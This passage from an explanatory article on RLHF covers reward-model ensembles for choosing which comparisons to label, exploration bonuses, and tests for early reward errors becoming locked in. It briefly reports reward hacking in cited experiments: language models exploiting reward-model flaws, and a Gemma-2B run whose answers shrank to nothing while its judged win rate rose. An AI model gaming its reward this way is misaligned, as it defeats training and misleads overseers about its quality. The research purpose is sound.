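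The method's advantage was smaller on AlpacaEval, an independent test in which another AI judge scores the answers. It clearly beat its closest rival on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, scoring 15.3 to 14.2. On the other two models the scores were nearly equal, but the method used about a third fewer labels on one and two-fifths fewer on the other.

Singhal and colleagues never train the reward models on the ensemble's own labels, because doing so would reinforce the models' errors. The language model still learns from those labels, though, and disagreement among the reward models can't reveal an error they all share. For example, if every reward model wrongly gives asking a lower score than answering directly, they agree, so the prompt never reaches the labeller and the language model learns to ask less often.

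### Paying the model to explore

The selection rules above choose among answers the language model happens to write. An *exploration bonus* changes what it writes by adding a term to the training objective that favours unfamiliar answers.

Some exploration bonuses don't encourage a language model to try rare answers. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, analyse a common bonus that favours reward models under which a language model could earn a high reward after subtracting the penalty for moving away from the reference model. They prove that with the standard penalty, the trained language model is no more likely to write rare answers than it would be without the bonus. With several other penalties, the bonus favours answers that the reference model already gives often, because the bonus itself includes the penalty.

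Li and colleagues correct this with a bonus that is larger for answers that are rare under the reference model. Training with the bonus generally led to better results than training without one. But rarity is an imperfect measure of what remains unknown, because an answer can be rare under the reference model even after people have compared hundreds like it.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, base the bonus on past comparisons instead. They warn that after a little unfavourable feedback, a language model may quickly stop producing a kind of answer, and the mistake can then last for many rounds. If d is the difference in features between two answers, their measure of uncertainty is proportional to

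√( dᵀ V⁻¹ d )

where V is a small constant times the identity matrix plus the sum of d dᵀ over all past comparisons. It is large when few comparisons have tested that kind of difference.

Suppose a single feature records whether an answer asks a question, and the constant is 1. After n comparisons between an answer that asks a question and one that doesn't, the uncertainty is proportional to 1/√(1 + n). It falls from 1 to 0.32 after nine such comparisons and to 0.10 after 99. Comparisons between two direct answers leave it unchanged. In the practical version, the bonus applies only to answers the model has already written, so it can make a rare kind of answer more common but doesn't directly encourage a kind that has never appeared.

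Developers often have old comparisons before the loop begins, and these change what is worth exploring. *Information-Directed Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, 2026) studies this in simple choice problems and simulated control tasks, not language models. Suppose old data leave a 95 percent chance that an unfamiliar option is worth one unit less than the familiar one, and a 5 percent chance that it is worth one unit more. The familiar option always has the same value, so choosing it reveals nothing. A third option, a test, is worth 0.1 units less than the familiar one but reveals whether the unfamiliar option is better.

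Thompson's rule never uses the test, because the test has no chance of being the best option. It tries the unfamiliar option about once in 20 attempts, and its average total loss over a long period is 1.9 units. *Information-directed sampling*, which Chen recommends, weighs the square of the expected loss against the information gained. It uses the test immediately, and its average loss is 0.15 units. The equivalent for a language model would be to request a comparison between two answers that no user would rank first, because the choice between them settles an important question about the reward.

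### How to detect lock-in

The win rate can rise even if an early error hasn't been corrected. In the example of vague questions, only 0.4 percent of the pairs that the current model writes are mixed. A reward model that misjudges every mixed pair loses at most 0.4 percentage points of accuracy across all the pairs the current model writes, and the win rate can still rise because the direct answers improve.

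The win rate can even rise while the model stops producing text. In one of the Gemma-2B runs by Oh and colleagues, the average length of 16 sample answers fell from 206 characters to zero by step 500, while the win rate measured by the judge rose from 50 to more than 70 percent.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, come closer to observing lock-in. They took a small language model through four rounds of collecting comparisons, training a reward model and training the language model. A much larger reward model labelled the comparisons and served as the true reward. In one version, the language model started each round from its state at the end of the previous one. After it had learned to exploit flaws in the reward model, new comparisons didn't restore its performance, and its average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth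 rounds.

Resetting the language model to its starting point before each round worked much better, especially when the reward model learned from all the comparisons collected so far. This suggests that the labels were not the only problem and that the language model was partly responsible. By the later rounds its answers had also become less varied, so there was less to learn from comparing them. But Wolf and colleagues didn't test whether more informative pairs of answers would have improved the language model without a reset, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the problem came from uninformative comparisons and how much from a language model that could no longer change.

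For a more direct test, researchers could deliberately reverse the labels for one kind of comparison in the first batch of half the runs, then give every run correct labels from then on. The two groups should start with different reward models. If the difference disappears as labels accumulate, the loop corrects itself, and the number of labels needed shows how slowly. If the difference remains however many labels are added, the early error has caused lock-in. Dai and colleagues did something similar for treatment allocation when they reversed the effect for the first 100 participants.

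To see the difference, researchers would have to test the reward models on a fixed set of comparisons that includes answers the current language model rarely writes. They should also record how often the language model writes the misjudged kind of answer, how many mixed pairs are available, and how many of these the rule selects. If mixed pairs are available but the rule doesn't select them, the problem is the selection rule. If there are none, a better rule can't help, and researchers need to change how the answers are produced, for example by resetting the language model or taking some answers from the reference model.

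An experiment on prompt selection also needs suitable control groups. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes comparing prompts chosen by disagreement against an equal number of random prompts and against a group matched for initial reward scores. Prompts that produce disagreement may be harder or invite longer answers, and a random control can't rule out those explanations for a difference in results. The pilot results include only the random control.

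Methods that rely on an ensemble need one more check, because all its members can make the same mistake. Researchers can ask people to label a random sample of the prompts on which the ensemble agrees. If the ensemble is wrong on 5 percent of those prompts, a sample of 100 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one error. Several people should label each pair of responses, since a single person who disagrees with the ensemble may have made a mistake or have unusual preferences.
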